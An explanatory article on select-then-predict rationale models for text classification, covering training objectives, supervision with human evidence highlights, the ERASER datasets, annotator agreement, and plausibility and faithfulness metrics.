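# Supervising rationale selectors with human evidence annotations

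## How a select-then-predict model works

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" to a film review or "false" to a claim. Most neural text classifiers output the label without a reason for it. A select-then-predict model first selects part of the input, called the rationale, and then predicts the label from that part alone, so the rationale serves as the explanation. The design dates from 2016, and researchers still build on it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) applies it to film reviews and images.

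Several datasets pair each label with the passages a human annotator highlighted as evidence for it, and a developer can train the selector to reproduce those highlights.

### Two modules and a mask

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give an example from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. The passage is about a girl named Susan who is planning a birthday party. It contains the sentences "she called all of her friends" and "she has five friends", followed by much detail about which friends can come (one is sick, another is going out of town, and a third has to ask her parents). The model is given the question of how many people Susan called and the proposed answer, 5, and must output true or false.

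A select-then-predict model consists of two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the passage and assigns each token (a word, or a piece of one) a one or a zero, producing a sequence called the mask. The predictor receives only the tokens marked with a one and outputs the label. For example, if the mask over "she has five friends" is 0 0 1 1, the predictor receives only "five friends". Implementations differ in how they blank out the other tokens. Dai and Goebel's replaces each one with a vector of zeros. Carton and colleagues, who build both modules from the pretrained language model BERT, substitute the vector that BERT uses for a hidden word, and they always leave the question and the proposed answer visible.

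In the Susan example, a selector trained without marked evidence produced a mask that left out "five", and the predictor output false. When Carton and colleagues replaced that mask with the human highlight, the same model output true.

Papers use different names for the parts. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the architecture and called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which presents a benchmark that pools seven datasets with human highlights, uses "encoder" for the selector instead.

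The advantage of a select-then-predict model is that its predictor, however complicated, cannot use words it never receives. Researchers therefore call such models faithful by construction. This guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector reads the whole passage before selecting which words to pass on.

### Training from labels alone

Lei and colleagues assumed that in most applications nobody would have marked any evidence, so they looked for a way to train the selector without it. Their test case was a set of beer reviews, in which the writer of each review also gives star ratings for appearance, smell and so on. The model has to predict a rating from a few words of the review. With the letters slightly changed, their objective is

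$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim g(x)}\Big[\ \lVert f(x,z)-y\rVert^2\ +\ \lambda_1\lVert z\rVert\ +\ \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|\ \Big]$$

Here $x$ is the text and $y$ is its correct label, a rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The selector $g$ assigns a probability to every possible mask, and $z$ is a mask drawn from it, whose entry $z_t$ is one or zero for token $t$. The predictor's output from the unmasked tokens is $f(x,z)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the masks the selector might draw, and the outer sum runs over the training examples.

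The first term in the bracket is the prediction loss, the squared difference between the predicted and the true rating. For a task with categories, such as true or false, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability given to the correct category shrinks. The second term counts the ones in the mask. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that without this term, nothing prevents the selector from keeping the entire text, in which case the model becomes an ordinary classifier. The third term counts the switches between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. For example, "she has five friends." has five tokens, counting the full stop. The mask 0 0 1 1 0 has two switches, while 1 0 1 0 0 keeps the same number of tokens but has three. The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$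 and $\lambda_2$, which set how much brevity and continuity matter relative to accuracy.

This formula uses no human highlights. The selector learns from the label, since a mask that drops the decisive words leads to a bad prediction and a high loss. A mask that keeps too many words incurs the size penalty. Lei and colleagues used human annotations only to check the result. They had about a thousand reviews in which each sentence was tagged with the aspect it describes. For appearance, 96% of the words kept by the best version of their selector were in sentences tagged as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline that picked the words with the highest attention weights. Beer reviews are an easy case, though, because reviewers often describe a beer's appearance in a separate sentence. Lei and colleagues chose the task because it leaves little doubt about what counts as a rationale.

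Later work often changes the size penalty so that the developer can set a target length. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) applies no penalty until the mask selects more than a chosen share of the text. Dai and Goebel penalise the squared distance from the target, whether the mask is too long or too short.

Choosing tokens is a yes-or-no step whose gradient is zero or undefined, as Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*. Developers therefore either estimate the gradient from sampled masks or replace the mask's ones and zeros with numbers between 0 and 1.

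Even with that workaround, training from labels is hard. A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible masks, more than a million for a sentence of twenty tokens, and the only feedback is whether the final label was correct. Dai and Goebel describe a "chicken and egg" problem, in which the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent. In some runs, training collapses and the selector keeps every token or none.

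### Training on human highlights

A human highlight gives the selector direct feedback. Carton and colleagues write the basic supervised objective by taking out the size penalty and putting a comparison with the highlight in its place:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(y,\hat y)\ +\ \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ell(h_t, z_t)$$

The first term is again the prediction loss, with $\hat y$ for the predictor's output and $\ell$ for cross-entropy. $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. The new symbol $h_t$ is 1 if the annotator highlighted token $t$ and 0 if not. Carton and colleagues relax the mask during training, so $z_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, in effect the selector's confidence that the token belongs in the rationale. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement with the annotator counts relative to predicting the correct label.

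The cross-entropy for one token is $-h_t\log z_t-(1-h_t)\log(1-z_t)$. If the annotator highlighted "five", the loss on that token is about 2.3 when the selector gives it 0.1 and about 0.1 when the selector gives it 0.9. For a token outside the highlight, the two losses are swapped. The size penalty can be dropped because the zeros in the highlight already train the selector to leave out unmarked tokens. In MultiRC the average text has 336 tokens and the average highlight has 52, so most of the terms in the sum train the selector to leave tokens out.

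The formula treats every token alike, and the prediction loss still trains the selector through the predictor. Both features have variants. For example, DeYoung and colleagues keep the size penalty and add the highlight loss to it.

Some developers avoid the joint problem by using a pipeline. In the version that DeYoung and colleagues describe, developers first train the selector to recognise highlighted sentences, then train a separate predictor on those sentences, with no shared parameters. No gradient has to pass through the mask, and nothing the predictor learns can influence what the selector keeps. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a recent example, in which one model marks the sentences of a report that count as evidence for any of a list of features, and a second model makes the prediction from the marked sentences. The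 first model learned from marks made by an ensemble of other models rather than by people. The paper also tests a setup in which the second model receives the full report alongside the marked sentences. This may well improve accuracy, but it no longer guarantees that the prediction rests only on the marked sentences.

### Hard selection and soft scores

All the models so far make a hard selection, in which each token is either kept or dropped at test time. Soft scoring instead gives each token a continuous weight, and the classifier still uses the whole text. Attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to a network's summary of the text, are a familiar example. A developer can display the highest-weighted words as if they were a rationale.

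Jain and colleagues object to reading soft scores that way because the vector at each position in a modern language network is contextual, meaning that it can carry information from any other word in the text. A large weight at "five" may therefore reflect "called" or "friends" as much as the number. Soft scores can still be used to select tokens. Jain and colleagues take the scores from an ordinary classifier, keep the top-scoring tokens, and train a new predictor on only those. The scores may misrepresent how the first classifier works, but this does no harm because the selected tokens are meant to explain the new predictor's output.

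A model can also apply soft weights to whole sentences. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used human highlights to train a network that estimates how likely each sentence is to be evidence. They multiplied each sentence's vector by that estimate and summed the results to represent the document. They hold that the sentences with the highest estimates are, by construction, the ones the model relied on most. This doesn't guarantee that the model relied mainly on those sentences, because many sentences with low weights can together outweigh them. The medical articles in their study run to about 300 sentences, and 300 sentences with a weight of 0.01 each would have a combined weight of 3, compared with 0.9 for a single strong piece of evidence. A hard mask would have set those small weights to zero.

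Both hard and soft masks can select either tokens or whole sentences. A token-level mask can keep "five friends" and drop "she has", while a sentence-level mask must keep or drop all of "she has five friends". *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses sentence-level masks. Selected sentences are easier to read, and there are far fewer possible masks to search, but the sentences include words that play no part in the decision. The dataset often determines the choice. Annotators marked whole sentences in MultiRC but single words in e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one short sentence follows from another. Carton and colleagues turn token-level masks into sentence-level ones by averaging the selector's token scores over each sentence and giving every token in it the same mask value.

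### From helping the classifier to explaining it

Asking annotators for their evidence predates these models and at first had nothing to do with explanation. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) aimed to train a better classifier with less labelled data. They reasoned that an annotator who has read a film review to classify it has already found the telling phrases, so marking them should take little extra work. They asked annotators to mark the words and phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it, and one of the three researchers marked up 1,800 reviews this way.

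They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. From each review $x$ they made contrast copies $v$, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and they required that

$$(w\cdot x - w\cdot v)\,y \ \ge\ \mu$$

where $w$ holds the word weights, $y$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and $\mu$ is a margin. (The full version tolerates some violations at a price.) In words, the classifier must be less sure of its answer once the evidence is gone. Accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. The finished classifier still read whole reviews and pointed to nothing in them. Nor did the highlights replace the rest of the text. When Zaidan and colleagues trained on the highlighted phrases alone, the classifier did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases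 cut out.

The aim shifted over the following decade. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues still aimed for accuracy, but they listed as a further merit that their model "naturally provides explanations for its predictions". The same year, Lei and colleagues made explanation the main goal and trained their model without highlights. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) compared Zhang and colleagues' network with a similar one that learned its sentence weights from labels alone. According to DeYoung and colleagues' summary, people preferred the explanations from the network trained on highlights. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) list three uses for these explanations: extra training signal for the task, supervision for models that explain themselves, and a standard for judging the explanations that models give.

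The last two uses are in tension, because a selector trained to match highlights will naturally score well against them. It therefore matters what selectors do without that training. A selector trained only on labels may find the evidence that people mark, or it may find other words that predict the label just as well. It keeps "five" only if doing so lowers the prediction loss, whereas a supervised selector keeps it partly because an annotator marked it, even though the two masks can look exactly the same. Supervision should make the rationale more convincing to people, which researchers call plausibility. It is much less clear whether the rationale remains as accurate an account of what the model used, which they call faithfulness.

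## What annotators mark and how far they agree

A selector trained on human highlights learns from what annotators marked, which depends on their instructions. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, some annotators are told to mark the words that justify or determine the label, others the essential words, and others words that are merely useful or relevant.

The wording of the instruction can change what annotators highlight. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) asked annotators checking claims against Wikipedia to consider whether, "given only the selected sentences", they would have strong reason to believe or reject the claim. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) asked people answering common-sense questions to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. Suppose a film review says "great" twice. Marking one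 "great" is enough under the first instruction, but under the second an annotator might mark neither, because deleting either one leaves the other in place. Human highlights in two datasets can therefore record quite different things.

### Seven datasets in one format

ERASER, the benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues assembled, puts seven English datasets into a common format.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length in tokens | What is marked | Share of text marked |
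|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 7,958 | 4,761 | Passages | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 6,363 | 3,583 | One passage | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 1,600 | 774 | Words and phrases | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | 97,957 | 327 | Sentences | 20.0% |
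| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question true? | 24,029 | 303 | Sentences | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 8,733 | 28 | Words of the question | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 549,309 | 16 | Words | 27.3% |

For e-SNLI, the table shows the number of sentence pairs. DeYoung and colleagues list 911,938 training items in their overview, but that is the number of individual sentences, which they store as separate documents.

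The Evidence Inference texts are full research articles, so they are long. Medical doctors recruited for *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), which introduced the dataset, wrote the questions and marked the evidence. The marked passage appeared in the article's abstract only 40.5% of the time. Eleven more doctors were hired for *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), which enlarged the collection by a quarter, to 12,616 questions.

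The highlights in BoolQ and MultiRC were originally collected for other purposes. Each BoolQ question came with the Wikipedia passage that answers it, but without the rest of the article. DeYoung and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia for the closest match to each passage and treated that passage, about 110 tokens long, as the highlight.

Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, collected MultiRC's evidence to check that no single sentence could answer a question. Crowdworkers wrote each question, gave a correct answer and listed the sentences needed to reach it. Khashabi and colleagues kept the questions that needed two to four sentences, then asked other workers to confirm that no single sentence was enough. Workers wrote the full list of right and wrong answer options only after this check. DeYoung and colleagues turned each option into a separate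 true-or-false example, so every option for a question has the same evidence sentences. In the birthday-party passage, a false answer of 3 would have the same highlight as the true answer, 5.

This is harmless when the same facts settle every option, as when the question asks for a count, but it can fail for other questions. One of Khashabi and colleagues' examples asks who is stalking a woman called Mary, and the sentences they list as answering it identify a man called Timothy. Another sentence, which reports the death of her boyfriend, Rick, gives the clearest reason to reject the option "Rick", but they do not list it.

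### Marking a label that someone else chose

e-SNLI has the most detailed rules of the seven. Each example consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed crowdworkers both sentences and the label. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. The rules for highlighting depended on the label:

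- For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on what was not obvious and to ignore wording that the two sentences share. For example, one premise says that an adult "holds a stick", and the hypothesis says the adult walks away "empty-handed". Those two phrases contradict each other, while "adult" doesn't help explain the contradiction because it appears in both sentences. The neutral rule was meant to keep workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis, but it also means that the position of the marks can reveal the label.

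Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that a highlight can justify a neutral label. In one of their examples, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. A worker can highlight "running on the sidewalk", but the label is neutral because the premise never mentions running, and a worker can't highlight missing text. Camburu and colleagues collected the highlights only as a step towards written explanations, in which workers can give such a reason.

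The words marked in CoS-E can also leave out part of the reason for an answer. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave one crowdworker per question the correct answer and asked for the words in the question that justify it. The worker had to highlight something to continue. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the answer is "have fun". The worker can mark "with friends", but the fact that people enjoy such meals is not in the question.

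In both datasets, and in most of Movie Reviews, annotators explained a label that they had not chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who is unsure about the label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess, and they recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person. FEVER's annotators chose the verdict and the evidence together. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) describes the same practice among the crowdworkers behind LiveNLI, a newer dataset for the same task as e-SNLI.

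### Enough evidence or all of it

A highlight is sufficient if a reader could judge the label from it alone. It is comprehensive if it contains all the evidence for the label. If a review says "great" twice, highlighting one may be sufficient, but a comprehensive highlight needs both.

The original Movie Reviews highlights were meant only to be sufficient. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything", and let them skim sections such as plot summaries. DeYoung and colleagues later hired people to highlight comprehensively all 200 test reviews, 199 BoolQ articles and 125 Evidence Inference articles. This took an average of 5 minutes per review, 21 per BoolQ article and 31 per Evidence Inference article. In the validation reviews, the original highlights cover about 7% of the text, while the comprehensive ones, made for 50 reviews, cover 19%.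 In Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%.

The training examples in these three datasets keep their original highlights, so training on Movie Reviews penalises a selector for selecting evidence that the annotator skipped. If the test highlights are incomplete too, the same selection counts as an error at test time.

DeYoung and colleagues describe the highlights in the other four datasets as comprehensive, more or less by default. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree about e-SNLI. They point out that workers could not mark the premise of a neutral pair, and that Camburu and colleagues accepted an explanation of a neutral or contradictory pair even if it gave only one piece of evidence.

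FEVER's annotations also appear to miss evidence. For 1% of the data, Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia, without a time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found only 72% of the experts' sentences, although 95% of the sentences they had marked were also in the experts' set. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them listing his films. The organisers of a later competition, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), found the evidence "often incomplete" and added correct sentences that the competing systems had retrieved. ERASER leaves out claims whose evidence is spread over several pages, so its version may be missing less, but a single page about an actor can still contain dozens of sentences that each show the person is an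 actor.

### Agreement and the ceiling it sets

Two annotators who mark a small part of a text will agree on most tokens by chance, because both leave most tokens unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each marks 20% of the tokens at random, they agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they instead agree on 90%, while still marking 20% each, their kappa is about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

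DeYoung and colleagues report kappa together with token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over highlighted tokens.

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 | Annotators per text | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 2 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 2 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 2 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 3 | 9,807 |
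| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2 | 24 |

Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one doctor marked each article. DeYoung and colleagues expect doctors would agree closely but did not test this.

Several of the figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The highest, for FEVER, is based on 24 texts. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked a sample and compared it with the existing highlights, so the figures do not measure how well two crowdworkers would agree. For the other three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. This inflates agreement, especially when there are only two annotators. In Movie Reviews, annotators scored 0.99 on recall but only 0.69 on precision. This pattern would be expected if the "majority" consisted of the tokens both people marked, since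 each person would have marked all of those. Two people who each mark 100 tokens and share 69 would have a token F1 of 0.69 against each other, but about 0.82 against their shared tokens.

In Zaidan and colleagues' own study of film reviews, annotators largely agreed about the strongest evidence, and much of their disagreement was over how much more to mark. Four annotators marked the same reviews, and the most thorough highlighted 11.4 phrases per review while the least thorough highlighted 5.0. Of the least thorough annotator's phrases, 80% overlapped with something the most thorough one had marked, but only 40% of the most thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with something the least thorough one had marked. Annotators disagreed more deeply about a few phrases. In reviews that two annotators classified differently, one marked four passages as reasons to call the review positive, and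 the other marked parts of the same passages as reasons to call it negative.

Agreement between people sets a rough ceiling on a selector's score. If a second person scores 0.65 against the CoS-E highlights, a selector with the same score is doing about as well as a person, and the remaining 0.35 cannot all count as the selector's mistakes. A selector can exceed this ceiling by learning one annotator's habits, as it might from the original Movie Reviews highlights, which all come from one person. It can also learn to predict what most annotators would mark, and so match the majority better than a typical individual does.

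### Combining several people's highlights

Most training examples in ERASER have a single highlight. HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, has several for many of its posts. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three crowdworkers label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and took the majority label. They set aside the 919 posts where all three disagreed. If the majority chose hate speech or offensive, two or three annotators, not always the ones who had labelled the post, highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked 5.5 tokens per post on average, and posts average 23 tokens. Normal posts have no highlights.

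Developers must decide how to combine these highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints one post that attacks supporters of immigration, with the words each of three annotators marked. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The intersection of the highlights therefore has four words, the majority highlight has six and the union has nine. A soft average keeps all nine and weights each word by the share of annotators who marked it (1, 0.67 or 0.33). Only the annotator who marked "idiot" labelled the post offensive instead of hate speech, so taking the majority discards both that label and the evidence for it.

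Mathew and colleagues use a soft average. They need weights that sum to 1 so that they can compare them with a model's attention, and they compute

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(m_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(m_s/\tau)}$$

where $m_t$ is the share of annotators who marked token $t$ and the sum runs over all tokens in the post. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour marked tokens. With $\tau = 1$, a token that everyone marked gets only 2.7 times the weight of an unmarked one. With $\tau = 0.2$, it gets about 148 times the weight. For normal posts, every token gets the same weight.

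Agreement on HateXplain is low. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, but can handle more than two annotators. Mathew and colleagues give this number when discussing the labels, but *Learning to Explain* (2026) lists it as agreement on highlights. Muscato and colleagues report separate values of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights.

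Some of the labels may be wrong, in which case the highlights for those posts justify the wrong answer. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the model's prediction differed from the dataset's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They did not review posts where the prediction matched the label, so their count does not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

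### Does the way of combining them matter?

Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on HateXplain and HateBRXplain, combining the annotators' highlights in different ways. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, and two experts marked each comment. They agreed more closely than HateXplain's annotators, with an alpha of 0.62 for highlights. The classifiers are not select-then-predict models, because they read the whole text and the highlights guided their attention weights. Of the two training methods, the table covers the one that adds a loss for the mismatch between attention and highlights. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the model ranks highlighted tokens above the rest.

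| Training highlight | HateXplain token F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain token F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Union | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Randomly sampled tokens | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Soft average, KL-divergence loss | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Soft average, soft cross-entropy loss | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

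Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer highlights generally work better, but these numbers only partly support that. The soft average with the KL-divergence loss, which penalises the gap between two distributions, is best on HateXplain, while the majority highlight is best on the Portuguese data, where the experts agreed more. The loss also matters more than whether the highlights are majority or soft average, since the same soft highlights give a token F1 of 0.68 with one loss and 0.47 with the other. The soft versions also used soft labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the highlights, and each model was trained with a single random seed. On HateXplain, randomly sampled tokens did almost as well as the majority highlight by token F1, which suggests this score is not very sensitive to the quality of the training highlights.

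The experiment also shows that a model can score above the level of agreement between annotators. On HateXplain, the tokens that two annotators both marked make up on average about 35% of the tokens that either marked, which corresponds to a token F1 of roughly 0.52. The best model in the table scores 0.68. Its score is higher because it is compared with the annotators' combined highlight, which is easier to predict than any one person's, not because it is better at interpreting the posts than they are.

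### Whose highlights

Majority votes and averages depend on who the annotators are. Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether highlights differ between groups of people. For each of 1,243 examples from CoS-E and the sentiment datasets SST-2 and DynaSent, they collected annotations from one person in each of six groups. The groups combined two age ranges (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). The 744 annotators, from the online platform Prolific, chose each label themselves and highlighted the words that supported it.

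Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only on the 522 examples where all six people chose the same label, to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about labels. White annotators' highlights were still closer on average to everyone else's, while young Black annotators' were further away, especially on the sentiment tasks. Agreement was lowest on CoS-E for all groups, which fits the earlier point that its questions often do not contain the reason for the answer.

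Jakobsen and colleagues then extracted the most influential words from 16 language models trained only on labels. On the sentiment tasks, these words usually matched the highlights of older annotators better than those of younger ones. The exception was young White annotators on SST-2. Token F1 averaged 0.29, with a modest gap of about 0.05 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. Only one person per group marked each example, so differences on a single example partly reflect the individual. The group averages are more reliable because each group had 26 to 50 annotators per dataset. A model's accuracy for a group did not predict how well its influential words matched that group's highlights, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the difference.

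## Plausibility and faithfulness, and how each is measured

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Much later work uses these definitions, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues use a narrower definition of faithfulness, under which a rationale is faithful if it consists of the input text the model relied on most. Such a rationale shows which words mattered, but not how the model combined them.

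### One without the other

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), gives an example of a plausible rationale that is not faithful. A select-then-predict model reads the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" and wrongly classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran". If the review had said "Hawaii", the model would have predicted positive. But the selector learned from human highlights, and annotators tend not to cite a country's name as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Readers would find that word convincing, although it did not decide the label. The model still counts as faithful by construction, since the predictor read only "disappointed".

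A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Dai and Goebel describe a model that predicts cancer from the hospital's name in radiology reports, because that name and cancer are correlated in its biased training data. The hospital's name would be a faithful rationale, but no doctor would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis.

The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the model used that reason. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome here. They therefore want researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the rationale. They would also exclude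 human-provided correct answers, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Overlap with human highlights

Researchers usually estimate plausibility by comparing a rationale with a human highlight. If $S$ is the set of tokens the selector kept and $H$ is the set the annotator highlighted, then precision $p$, recall $q$ and token F1 are

$$p=\frac{|S\cap H|}{|S|},\qquad q=\frac{|S\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

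Suppose an annotator highlights "all of her friends" in the clause "she called all of her friends", and the selector keeps "she called all of her". The highlight has 4 tokens, the selection has 5, and they share 3. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and token F1 is 0.67.

Token F1 takes no account of whether the selected tokens form phrases. DeYoung and colleagues therefore add a score for whole spans, based on intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision. For a selected span $a$ and a highlighted span $b$,

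$$\mathrm{IOU}(a,b)=\frac{|a\cap b|}{|a\cup b|}$$

A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with any highlighted span is above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected spans that match, recall is the share of highlighted spans that have a match, and span F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

In the example, the two spans share 3 tokens and together cover all 6, so their IOU is exactly 0.5. A match requires an IOU above 0.5, so the selection counts as a complete miss and the span F1 is 0. If the selector had left out "she", the IOU would have been 3/5 and the span F1 would have been 1, while token F1 would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.75. For a single pair of spans, the IOU equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, where $F_1$ is the token F1, so the threshold is equivalent to a token F1 above two thirds.

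Both scores need a hard selection. For models that give each token a continuous score, DeYoung and colleagues use AUPRC. They lower a threshold step by step from the highest score, keep every token above it, and record precision and recall at each step. One standard way to compute the area under the resulting curve is

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\sum_k (q_k-q_{k-1})\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the precision and recall after the top $k$ tokens. Suppose an annotator highlights "five friends" in "she has five friends", and the model ranks the words "five", "has", "friends", "she". The first highlighted word appears at rank 1, where precision is 1, and the second at rank 3, where precision is 2/3. Each adds half of the recall, so the AUPRC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

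An AUPRC means little without a baseline for the same dataset. In long texts, random scores give an AUPRC close to the share of tokens that annotators highlighted, and in short texts the AUPRC can be much higher than that share. DeYoung and colleagues measured 0.014 for random scores on Evidence Inference, 0.244 on FEVER and 0.594 on CoS-E. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore far better than chance on Evidence Inference but worse than chance on CoS-E.

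All of these overlap scores have a problem when the model is wrong, because human highlights support the correct label, while a rationale has to explain the label the model predicted. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for training rationale extractors, points this out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a review that opens by praising a film's special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model that predicts "positive" might highlight the praise, while an annotator justifying the correct label, "negative", would probably highlight the ending. The overlap could then be zero, even though a person defending "positive" would also point to the praise. Chan and colleagues ran a user study for this reason.

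Another problem is that most comparisons use a single reference highlight. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this ignores other valid ways to justify a label, especially in subjective tasks such as hate speech detection. They add that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise. A medical explanation with flawed reasoning might convince a layperson because of its technical wording, while a doctor would notice the flaw.

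### Deleting words to test faithfulness

The standard faithfulness scores use no human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues delete words and record how the model's confidence changes, much as Zaidan and colleagues did with their contrast copies in 2007. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to class $j$ after reading the text $x$, where $j$ is the class it predicts from the full text. If $r$ is the rationale and $x\setminus r$ is the text without it, then

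$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 from the full text, 0.55 with the rationale removed and 0.80 from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The model loses much of its confidence without the rationale and keeps most of it when given only the rationale, so both scores suggest that the rationale mattered. Either score is negative if deleting text makes the model more confident in that class.

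Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how a highlight affects the model's prediction. A highlight that gives a human reader enough evidence can still score poorly on sufficiency, because the model may need other words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that human highlights do not necessarily do well on either score.

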